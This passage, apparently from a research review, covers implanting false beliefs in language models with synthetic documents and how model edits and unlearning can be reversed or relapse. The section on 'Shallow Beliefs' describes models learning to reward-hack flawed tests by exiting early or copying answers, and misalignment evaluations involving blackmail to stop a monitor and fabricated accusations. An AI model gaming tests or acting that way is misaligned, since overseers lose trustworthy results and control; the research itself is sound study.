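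No published study appears to have implanted a false account with several interdependent parts, removed it, and checked each part. The closest is Le-Cascarino's student project, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, which used SDF to insert a belief and further training to reverse it. Slocum and colleagues say they studied isolated beliefs, and that some uses would require larger, interconnected systems of beliefs. Although their accounts contain supporting claims, their tests mainly measure whether a response fits the false account or the true one. A geology model could pass such a test by saying that the continents move, and still believe that the mountains formed as the Earth shrank.

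### Reversing single-fact edits

Researchers have studied reversal more closely for single-fact edits. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed a method that needs only the edited weights, with no record of what the edit was. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

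Each u and v is a unit vector, and the singular values σ give the size of each term, largest first. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix that has to be large enough to override the old answer, so it should appear mainly in the first few terms. The method deletes those terms. In GPT-2 XL, the first term pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms.

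They tested the method on 310 edits, each made separately. These are the results with the most successful number of deleted terms for each model:

| Model | Original answer returns | Edited answer remains | Neither (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 1.3% | 4% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% | 11% |

The method was better at removing the edit than at restoring the original answer. For a false belief system, cases in the last column would be only partial successes, because the model would have lost the false belief without regaining the true one.

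Deleting whole terms can also undo edits that were meant to be kept. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used a list of the facts to reverse to learn which entries within the terms to shrink. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, deleting the leading terms preserved the model's answers for only 21% of the edits that were supposed to stay. The selective method preserved 74%, though a comparison method that re-edited the model preserved 85%. They conclude that a moderate number of edits can be separated. Their edits came from standard collections of separate facts, and beliefs that support one another may be harder to separate.

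The old answer can also return without any change to the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained sequences of 16 artificial word vectors to put in front of a question, using 1,000 edited facts, and tested them on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the sequences restored the original model's top answer in 80.07% of cases. A version made of ordinary text restored it in 49.0%. The sequences also improved recall in unedited models by 53.9%, so they may partly work by helping a model retrieve facts in general.

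These results support Holmov and colleagues' view that single-fact edits often suppress an old belief without erasing it. If the edit was false and the old belief was true, reversing the edit can recover knowledge the model still has. This doesn't help with a model that learned the old geology in pretraining, because it has no earlier true belief to recover.

It is not known whether the same methods would work on beliefs implanted by SDF. SDF usually trains a LoRA adapter, a separate set of small matrices that are added to the model's weights, so anyone who still has the adapter can undo the training exactly by removing it. Without the adapter, an editor would have to find the change within the combined weights. Slocum and colleagues found that even rank-one adapters could implant strong beliefs if training lasted ten times as long, which gives some reason to try Youssef and colleagues' method.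 But SDF's changes need not be as large as ROME's, and smaller changes might not appear among the leading terms.

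## What makes some beliefs harder to displace than others

SDF is least reliable when a claim badly contradicts what the model already believes, so some beliefs are evidently harder to displace than others. Such beliefs are often called entrenched, which could mean four things for a language model. The table applies each meaning to c, the belief that the continents have never moved.

| Sense | What it would mean for c |
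|---|---|
| Confidence | The model gives c a very high probability. |
| Exposure | The model met c thousands of times in training. |
| Support | Other beliefs, such as b and s together, imply c. |
| Shared computation | The model uses the same internal processing for c as for many other beliefs. |

These often occur together but don't have to. A model could be sure of a fact it has rarely read, or have read a popular myth thousands of times without believing it. They also call for different remedies. An editor can remove the supports for c before changing c itself, but can't undo exposure, only try to outweigh it. AGM's entrenchment ordering ranks all beliefs on one scale, which Almeida and Casals note can misrepresent importance that depends on context.

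*Martingale Score* (2025) uses "belief entrenchment" in another sense, to mean a fault in how a model reasons rather than a property of one belief. An entrenched model systematically tends to move further towards what it already leans to, regardless of the evidence. An ideal Bayesian reasoner can't predict which way its next piece of evidence will move it, so a model is entrenched in this sense if its current leaning predicts the direction of its next update.

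### Confidence

Slocum and colleagues found that SDF worked better for false claims that already had some probability under the original model. In a smaller experiment that also measured the beliefs around an implanted claim, a researcher used SDF to train Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on three false claims: wrong baking advice (such as using frozen butter in cake batter), the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. For each claim, a probe scored 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, 20 negations of such statements, and 20 unrelated statements. One statement related to the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

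| Claim | Model | Implanted claim, before and after | Related statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

The implanted claim with the lowest starting score also had the lowest final score, which fits Slocum and colleagues' result, although six cases are very few. But among the related statements and their negations, scores near 0 or 1 moved more than scores in the middle. The researcher concluded that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

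That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A statement that ought to become more likely has more room to rise from 0.1 than from 0.9. If evidence multiplied the odds by nine, even an ideal reasoner would move from 0.1 to 0.5, but from 0.9 only to 0.99. The training also made the probe worse at separating obvious truths from obvious falsehoods. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. This blurring would pull extreme scores towards the middle, but unrelated statements showed no such trend, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

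High confidence seems to protect a belief somewhat, but it does not reliably predict how hard the belief is to displace. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* supports this, finding that beliefs with equal probability moved by different amounts when challenged.

### Exposure

The evidence about frequency is more consistent. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million weights on 10,000 invented biographies. Some people's biographies appeared ten times as often as others', in varying words. By the end of training, the models answered questions about both groups about equally well despite the difference in exposure.

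The experimenters then tried to remove facts such as a person's employer. Gradient ascent reduced the smallest model's accuracy on questions to below 20% for both groups. But when they gave it the beginning of a biography to complete, it scored about 20 points higher for the people who appeared more often in its training data. Larger models could still complete even more of the biographies while failing the questions.

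The same pattern held for real facts, such as capitals and who wrote a book, in OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. The common facts appeared in that text at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. Unlearning suppressed the common facts less than the rare ones for a similar loss of general ability. Even when the model stopped giving a common answer, its judgement that the answer was true stayed at 99% or more of its original level.

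How often a fact appeared in training also affects how easily a prompt can override it. *LMEnt* (2025) tested this on a model with a billion weights trained on Wikipedia, by stating that the capital of France is Rome and then asking for the capital. Such changes worked best when the subject and the original answer had rarely appeared together in training. Answers that had fluctuated between right and wrong during training were also easier to change. Surprisingly, changes also worked better when the new answer had rarely appeared with the subject.

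Two weaker findings also suggest that frequency protects a belief. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), a change to the weights that targeted no particular fact disturbed common relations, such as a country's largest city, less than rare ones. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found, from examples checked by hand, that the edits lost in later training tended to involve rarer words. A new belief may therefore also need frequency to survive later training.

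This suggests that correcting a model trained only on text from before 1914 is likely to be harder than removing an old geology implanted in a modern model. *PULSE* (2025) found a large difference of this kind in models that handle images as well as text. Unlearning something learned in finetuning reduced their general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning something learned in pretraining reduced it by over 90%.

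### Connections and support

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that facts about well-connected things were easier to change than other facts, which is evidence against the idea that connections protect beliefs. They built a network of 432,562 verified facts and counted a fact as popular if many other facts had the same answer. They then finetuned four models from 2026, with 2 to 31 billion weights, on false replacements, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France. Among nearby facts that a model had previously answered correctly, it more often got the popular ones wrong after finetuning. Changing a popular fact also tended to spread more errors, though this was clear and consistent in only one model.

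Some of the popular facts may have been weakly held. A model that guesses "United States" whenever it's unsure of someone's nationality will often be right, and a small disturbance could change such a guess. The damage was also broad. In Qwen3.5 9B, 94% of the tested facts one step from the change turned wrong, as did 75% of those five steps away. Zhang and colleagues note that their measure describes the answer, not the whole fact.

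Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, reported a result closer to the usual idea of entrenchment. They arranged facts from four subjects in hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific cases, and tried to change them in 13 models with AlphaEdit and an unlearning method. With enough examples, they could change specific cases almost perfectly, but success with broad concepts levelled off at a lower rate. History resisted change more than biology, economics or physics did, but they don't establish why.

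The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers that became wrong by accident, whereas the *KnowledgeSmith* tests required a specific new answer. A central belief could be easy to disrupt and still hard to replace, since replacing it properly means changing many other answers too.

Neither study tests the kind of support that matters for a false belief system, in which one belief is a reason to hold another. Two facts about Paris share a name, but neither is a reason to believe the other. No published experiment appears to compare beliefs that have many kernels with beliefs that have few, while keeping confidence and exposure equal. An experimenter could do this with invented theories by stating a central claim equally often in each theory and varying only how many other claims imply it. Thagard and Verbeurgt's constraint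 model predicts that the best-supported claims would be the hardest to remove on their own.

### Shared computation

A model may also use the same internal processing for many cases, which makes it hard to change just one of them. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, propose that cases a model treats as the same kind activate a common component, a "lifted state". The state has a filter z, which determines how strongly a case activates it, and a value φ, which it adds to the model's processing. For a case that the model represents as q, the state contributes

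v = aφ, where a = σ(zᵀq)

and σ turns the match between filter and case into an activation level. Suppose the activation levels of two cases differ by at most ε₁ before a revision and ε₂ after it. Then the changes they receive through this state can differ by at most

ε₁‖φ₁‖ + ε₂‖φ₂‖

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the values before and after, and ‖φ‖ is the size of φ.

In the geology example, a model might use one state for every case of matching animals on separate lands, and that state might support a land bridge as the explanation. Suppose its value is 1 and its activation is 0.9 for South America and Africa and 0.8 for Alaska and Siberia. If an editor reverses the value to −1, the contributions change by −1.8 and −1.6. These changes differ by only 0.2, the most the formula allows, so the edit weakens the true belief about the Bering Strait almost as much as the false one about South America and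 Africa. To separate the cases, the model has to represent them differently, change the filter, or develop another state.

Park and Choi tested the idea with numbers. Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters learned to label multiples of 2 and 5 positive and multiples of 3 negative, without seeing any multiples of 4. They generally extended the positive label to multiples of 4. The models then trained on examples that labelled multiples of 4 negative, along with more examples of the earlier rules. Most learned the exception but began mislabelling other even numbers. Accuracy fell less on multiples of 5, although they had the same positive label. The pattern appeared with full finetuning, LoRA and examples in the prompt.

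This evidence is indirect, because Park and Choi didn't look for the states inside the models. Multiples of 5 were also easier to recognise than multiples of 4. The test excluded numbers that belonged to two groups, so every multiple of 5 ended in 5, whereas telling multiples of 4 from other even numbers takes the last two digits. That difference alone could explain the larger spillover onto even numbers. Most of the models still learned the exception, so shared computation seems to affect how hard a revision is to contain more than how hard it is to make.

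### An old association under a new belief

The most worrying evidence about SDF concerns a belief that seemed to have changed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use documents to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. The narrow behaviour was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a test to get the reward without doing the task. Stating in the prompt during training that reward hacking is acceptable can stop the wider misbehaviour, so Jose and Stastny asked whether a model that already believed reward hacking was acceptable would be protected without the prompt.

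Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 generated documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then passed belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It applied the belief to related tasks and maintained it in debate. It also judged its own reward hacking more favourably than the original model did.

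The models then underwent reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which they could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers. Models with and without the document training learned to pass this way almost every time.

The misalignment score averaged ten measures. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or to fabricate a rule violation by a human colleague to gain influence. The four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without scored 0.25 to 0.36 (permutation test, p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs). The models with documents scored worse on all ten measures. When the prompt replaced the documents,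 reward hackers scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

A second set of about 19,000 documents taught a new association by describing reward hackers as favoring consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. Reward hacking alone had little effect on how often the original model gave such answers. The model gave them much more often when it was trained on the documents before the same reinforcement learning, but not when it was trained on the documents alone. SDF could therefore influence later learning when no existing association conflicted with the new one.

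Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had linked reward hacking with bad conduct in general, and that the documents changed the model's stated beliefs without breaking this link, so later training still drew on it. Holmov and colleagues similarly found that original facts remain encoded after single-fact edits, though Jose and Stastny's evidence is only behavioural. A geology model could likewise pass every direct test of its belief in moving continents but still rely on the old theory when later trained on fossils or earthquakes.

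There are other readings:

- The documents may have strengthened the old link. If the link had merely survived, misalignment should have been about the same as without the documents, not worse. Jose and Stastny favour this explanation for the increase. One of their sample documents opens with an AI's exploitation of a boat-racing game as a warning, before explaining that such exploits became useful.
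- The dose may have been too small. It was ten times what Slocum and colleagues used for each claim, but tiny beside pretraining. Jose and Stastny trained LoRA adapters, and training all the weights might do more.
- The documents may have covered the wrong thing. A model can consistently believe that reward hacking is useful for finding weaknesses and that cheating on an ordinary programming task is wrong. Its more favourable view of its own hacking counts against this, but the documents didn't discuss the specific exploits in detail.
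- Encouraging a trait may simply be easier than preventing one. The two experiments differed in this respect as well as in whether an association already existed.

The document training also raised misalignment on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning. The difference between the groups remained without that test (p = 0.016). The study used only one model and one training environment, and models may associate reward hacking unusually closely with bad character. Even so, the result shows a gap in the usual belief tests, which don't check how a new belief affects later learning.

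### Inventing grounds for a belief

A model may also defend a belief by inventing reasons for it. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, changed what six reasoning models believed they had been asked to do. Ou recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to write a haiku about, say, a quark, then added the quark-specific part of that activity while the model read a request for a haiku about a cellphone. When asked to quote the request, the models gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose haikus Ou could score reliably, 99% of the haikus were about the injected topic.

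Warnings rarely helped. Even when the prompt named the true topic, fewer than 5% of answers were about that topic alone. In one model, 29% of the warned cases included reasoning that the user had made a mistake. In one case, the user had written "blockchain", but the reasoning included "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", and the model then produced a haiku about mitochondria. Such reasoning appeared in 8% of cases after a vague warning and 46% after one that named the true topic.

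This looks like Quine's web of belief, in which peripheral beliefs are revised to preserve central ones. The geology model keeps c by attributing contrary evidence to the instruments, and Ou's models keep their supposed task by attributing it to the user. In both cases, clearer contrary evidence requires more explaining away.

But the comparison is weak. The injected belief concerns the current request and disappears with the conversation, whereas c is a stored belief with supports. Nothing else the model believes depends on having received a request about quarks. The stories also don't seem to keep the belief in place. In the other 71% of warned cases, the model simply asserted the injected topic, and the haikus were much the same. The injected activity probably sustained the belief, since the model could still draw on it while writing.

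The injection might also have changed something more like a perception than a belief. Ou argues that it didn't, because the models misreported even a warning that the injection hadn't touched, and because they accepted the correction when the wrong topic came from ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues' model that defended the Kansas result with invented rural turnout is a closer parallel to the old geology. Its belief was in the weights, and its defence came from another part of the same false account.

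## How removed beliefs return

A removed belief can return in two ways. The first is that the model infers it again from beliefs it still has or later acquires. For example, an editor might remove only c and b from the geology model. If later training teaches the model b again, perhaps through an old travel book about sunken lands, that also restores c through s or d.

In the second route, the belief remains in the weights after the edit. The editor only stopped the model from stating or using it, and later training undoes that suppression, even if the training data doesn't support c or mention continents.

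Cutting more supports blocks only the first route, and erasing c more thoroughly from the weights blocks only the second.

### Measuring whether a fact is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules out the first route. They chose independent facts, so knowing some would not help the model guess the rest. After applying an unlearning method to all of them, they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had removed the information, this retraining could not bring back the tested facts.

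Their definition of removal is that the final weights should not depend on what the answer was. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, but a model that had lost this fact would have the same weights if the year had been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

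Their harmless test data included the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge questions from an exam called MMLU, and invented birthdays. Llama 3 8B had learned the first two kinds in pretraining, and the researchers taught it the birthdays by finetuning. They tried three unlearning methods. One combined gradient ascent on the target facts with ordinary training on material the model should retain, one trained the model on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disrupted the model's internal activity when it processed the target material.

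The recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy on the tested facts, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scored 68%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of its accuracy above guessing had returned. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other questions to 25%, the dates largely returned.

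For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after training on four fifths of them, so the facts were independent, and those two methods may have removed nearly all the information.

Since the facts are independent, inference can't explain why the dates returned. AGM's Recovery postulate doesn't describe their return either. Under that postulate, lost beliefs return when the reasoner accepts the abandoned belief again, but this model was never shown the tested facts again. To get the same result in AGM, the model would have to retain conditionals between unrelated events, such as "if the World Health Organization dates from 1948, then Sputnik went up in 1957".

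If a removed fact returns, the information was still in the model. A fact's failure to return is weaker evidence that the information was gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would leave the rest hidden, as Deeb and Roger note. They tested one difficult case by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then training only the second half to hide some birthdays and still answer questions about others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

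A false belief system doesn't meet the test's main condition, because its beliefs are not independent. If retraining on b brought back c, the method might have only suppressed c, or the model might have inferred c from b. To distinguish these, an experimenter could use the same method to remove the old geology and some invented birthdays together, then retrain on the birthdays alone. Birthdays have no bearing on continents, so if c returned, the method must have only suppressed it. If c returned only after retraining on b, inference would be the more likely explanation.

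### When a model only seems to have lost everything

Even a total collapse in accuracy doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies unlearning by whether it also destroys other knowledge and whether brief retraining reverses it. In one experiment, the researchers made 100 successive removals from Yi-6B, an open model, using gradient ascent on research abstracts and computer code. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and then retrained the model on the removed text.

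| Learning rate | Removed text, after removal | Removed text, after retraining | Other text, after removal | Other text, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The original model scored 78.9% on the removed text and 65.5% on the other text. The retraining used the removed text, so the model could have just learned that text again. The other text is better evidence because accuracy on it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the retraining didn't include it.

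Before retraining, the models in the last two rows both seemed ruined, but their internal activity differed greatly. On the removed text, one measure put the activity of the middle row's model at a distance of 11.5 from the original's and that of the last row's model at 133. After retraining, the distances were 1.4 and 105. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near a model's output can ruin its answers while leaving its earlier processing almost intact.

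Their main experiments never produced a lasting loss of the target with little other damage. The closest case came from a method that changes only selected weights. Accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on other text also fell by 14 points, and retraining on unrelated text is an easier test than retraining on the removed text. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the removed text was enough to restore performance.

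### Which later training uncovers a belief

Deliberate retraining is useful for measurement, but a user who finetunes a model for another purpose could also revive a removed belief. Researchers call this benign relearning when the new training text is harmless and doesn't contain the removed facts.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to test whether the topic of the new text matters. These results are for gradient ascent. A score of 1 would mean the model's answers contained all the wording of its original answers, in the same order.

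| Removed knowledge | After removal | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Meaningless filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that text more relevant to the removed material generally revives more of it. The second row fits this less well, because closely related text about films and celebrities and loosely related text about car brands had almost the same effect.

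In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that the texts in BLUR differed in length, so some models received more training than others. They gave every text the same number of training steps and took the best score reached during training. The advantage of relevant text largely disappeared, and for Harry Potter even the filler did about as well. Taking the best score could hide a modest effect of relevance, but relevance does not seem to have caused the large differences in the original comparison.

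They propose that the form of the sentences matters more. To test this, they used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and made a model forget ten of those authors. They then tried to bring back the answers to questions that gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. They used two retraining sets, one with other questions about the same authors and one with questions of the same form about different authors.

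After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same authors never restored the names, but training on the questions about different authors restored them after a few updates. With SCRUB, another unlearning method, training on these questions could restore the names completely.

Yoon and colleagues trace this to the repeated wording of the answers. Unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names. Once the model relearned the phrases from questions about other authors, the names came back too. But part of the difference may come from the direction of the questions. Those about the same authors contained their names, so training on them taught the model to go from a name to a birthplace, while the test went from a birthplace to a name. ROME's edits also worked in only one direction.

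For the geology model, training on a true statement could therefore bring back a false one. Suppose an editor suppresses the answer "a land bridge" to the question of what once joined South America and Africa. Later training might include the question of what once joined Alaska and Siberia, for which "a land bridge" is correct. This true answer doesn't imply b, but learning it could revive b if the editor had mainly suppressed the phrasing.

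As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions before unlearning, so that the model couldn't pass by suppressing its answer to one wording. After 50 unlearning steps, the names no longer returned, and the model kept more of its knowledge about other authors. An editor removing b could likewise vary how the training text expresses it.

### Why the weights move back

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied relapse in networks small enough for researchers to read the weights directly. Each network had two layers and learned to recognise several groups of true-or-false variables, answering yes when every variable in at least one group was true. The team erased one group, then retrained the network on examples of the others for up to 60 passes. They counted the erased group as recovered if the network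 recognised it 80% of the time.

| Method of erasure | Networks in which the group returned | Median passes until it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 |
| Task vector | 83% | 14 |
| Distillation | 0% | – |

Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, using only examples that exclude the erased group. The second network's weights had almost nothing in common with the original encoding of that group, while the other methods left the encoding almost unchanged.

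To find out how the group returned, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights. Let d₀ be the difference between the erased and original weights, and d the change during retraining. The share of d that lies along the same line as d₀ is

‖d∥‖ / ‖d‖

where d∥ is the part of d parallel to d₀. For groups of four variables, random changes would average about 0.42. The task-vector networks averaged 0.96 to 1.00 when retrained on unrelated groups. Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining reverses the erasure and doesn't just disturb it at random.

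The high share doesn't fully establish this. The variables in a group all play the same role, so training may tend to change their weights together, which would also produce a high share. The share was about as high for groups that were never erased. The return of the erased groups is stronger evidence, though these networks are far simpler than a language model.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the directions in which the model's internal activity varied. A few dominant directions, which many pieces of text shared, accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changed activity along these, and retraining often reversed over 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were much more durable. In a simplified model of training, they derive

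recovery along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−aσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and a is a constant. As an invented example, if aT is 0.5, a direction with variance 10 recovers 99% of its original state, while one with variance 0.1 recovers only 5%.

This helps explain why training on one fact can revive another. If the editor suppresses c by changing processing that the model also uses for unrelated facts, training on those facts tends to restore both that processing and c.

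### More durable removal

Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, discounts the dominant directions when calculating how to change the model. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the training updates. They then applied Deeb and Roger's test to the dates of twentieth-century events. MLP Breaking, in the last row, makes the MLPs' outputs as unlike the originals as possible.

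| Method | Dates, after removal | Dates, after retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

This is a large improvement on 2024 methods. The last combination kept accuracy on the dates close to the 25% expected from guessing and lost little general knowledge. With RMU, most of the gain came from CIR. A longer or different retraining might still recover more. After trying many training settings, Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge of an earlier model designed to resist finetuning.

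A low relapse rate can also mean that a model has become bad at learning. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, therefore measured relapse along with the ability to learn new tasks. Their method, UMU, rehearses relapse in advance. It retrains a copy of the model on the removed facts and records the resulting change in the weights, Δ. It then adds Δ to both the model and a fixed reference copy, and trains the model to minimise

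L_forget(θ + Δ) + λ L_keep(θ + Δ)

The first term penalises the return of removed facts. The second, weighted by λ, penalises differences from the reference on everything else. The reference has also received Δ, so the second term doesn't penalise ordinary learning that the model and the reference share.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on facts about real people that it had learned in pretraining. The base method combined gradient ascent with training on facts to keep. Each relapse figure is the highest accuracy on removed facts across several training settings. The new task was sorting news stories by subject.

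| Method | Relapse after retraining on 10% of the removed facts | Relapse after general instruction training | Accuracy on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 48.1% | 33.3% | 80.9% |
| With UMU | 11.1% | 9.9% | 84.8% |
| With UMU, but Δ not added to the reference | 8.9% | 8.1% | 78.9% |

The version that relapsed least was also the worst at learning the new task, so measuring only relapse would have made it look best. A similar doubt applies to Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks, because they failed to relearn the erased group even when examples of it were mixed in with the others.

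All three versions scored 0% on the removed facts before retraining. That is suspiciously low for multiple-choice questions, since a model without the facts should sometimes guess correctly. The models may still have had the facts and learned to avoid the correct answers.

Other recent methods also slow relapse. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating its entries separately. After retraining on a tenth of the removed material, less of that material could be extracted from the model than from one unlearned with ordinary updates, whichever unlearning objective was used. Combined with NPO, the method kept the model close to one that had never learned the material. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method's error rate on removed knowledge was still 0.74 after three passes of retraining, while NPO's fell from 0.74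 to 0.49.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) disputes the advice in some earlier work to move the weights as far as possible from the original, because a random, destructive change can also move them a long way without any meaningful unlearning. It matters more whether the change concentrates on weights that are important for the target and spares those needed for other knowledge. In a false belief system, these two sets of weights may overlap heavily, because the false belief c and the true beliefs about fossils concern the same continents.

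### The order in which a model learned things

How well a removal works also depends on the model's training history. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, finetuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then used identical procedures to unlearn one of them, a set of standard refusals. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, models unlearned the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. The loss in mathematical ability caused by unlearning also varied by more than 20 points depending on the training order.

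They proved a version of this for linear regression. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between the weights of two models trained in different orders, then after t steps of gradient ascent it becomes

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the data to forget and the step size. If M stretches part of the difference by 10% per step, that part is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. The two models therefore can't both end up like a model trained without the forgotten data. The proof covers only methods that use nothing but the data to forget, so training on other text at the same time could avoid the problem.

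In another experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same kind of answer in six different training orders, then made it unlearn one. Only the unlearned wording became much less likely in four of the orders, but both did in the other two. So an editor who doesn't know a model's training history can't predict from the method alone whether a removal will be superficial.

### Implanted beliefs may be a poor test

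Deeb and Roger warn that tests on finetuned facts may overestimate how well unlearning works, because most of the knowledge people want to remove comes from pretraining. They suspect finetuning makes relatively superficial changes. *PULSE* similarly found that removing something learned in pretraining did far more damage to a model's general ability than removing something learned in finetuning.

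The warning doesn't hold for every method. With RMU, even the finetuned birthdays returned. Yoon and colleagues also finetuned their model on invented authors, whose names came back easily. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama, retraining on a tenth of the facts removed with RMU raised the score from 14% to 88% for finetuned facts and from 0% to 53% for pretrained ones. The two tests used different measures, however. The recency effect also matters, because a belief implanted just before an experiment may be especially slow to unlearn.

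The warning still matters for experiments on false belief systems, which would probably implant the system by finetuning. If an editing method removed an implanted geology from a modern model and the geology did not return, that would be weak evidence that the method would work on a model trained only on pre-1914 text. A fairer test would apply the method to both models and then retrain each on the same unrelated facts. It would also have to check c, b, s and d separately, because if c alone returned, the model could infer b and d from it.

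## What else an edit or a removal damages

An editor could remove the old geology permanently and still leave the model worse than before. The model might lose true beliefs about related subjects, such as the Bering land bridge, or general abilities, such as arithmetic. It might also get worse at telling real things from invented ones. A belief that rested only on a false one should go too, so losing it doesn't count as damage.

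### True beliefs near the target

Most tests of unlearning use one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about everything else, often from a general exam such as MMLU. These tests barely cover the subjects in between. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tests those subjects. It was built from a standard set of 1,273 exam questions about biological weapons. A language model named the topic of each question, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, a search system ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles. The language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article, which produced 352,961 different questions.

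For the influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include other flu viruses. Rhinoviruses come between 50th and 100th, herd immunity between 250th and 500th, and articles beyond that are mostly unrelated. The ripple effect at distance x is the average loss of accuracy there:

R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after), over topics at distance x

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target and less further away, but they differed in how far the damage reached:

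| Method | How it works | Accuracy further from the target |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge | Recovers smoothly with distance |
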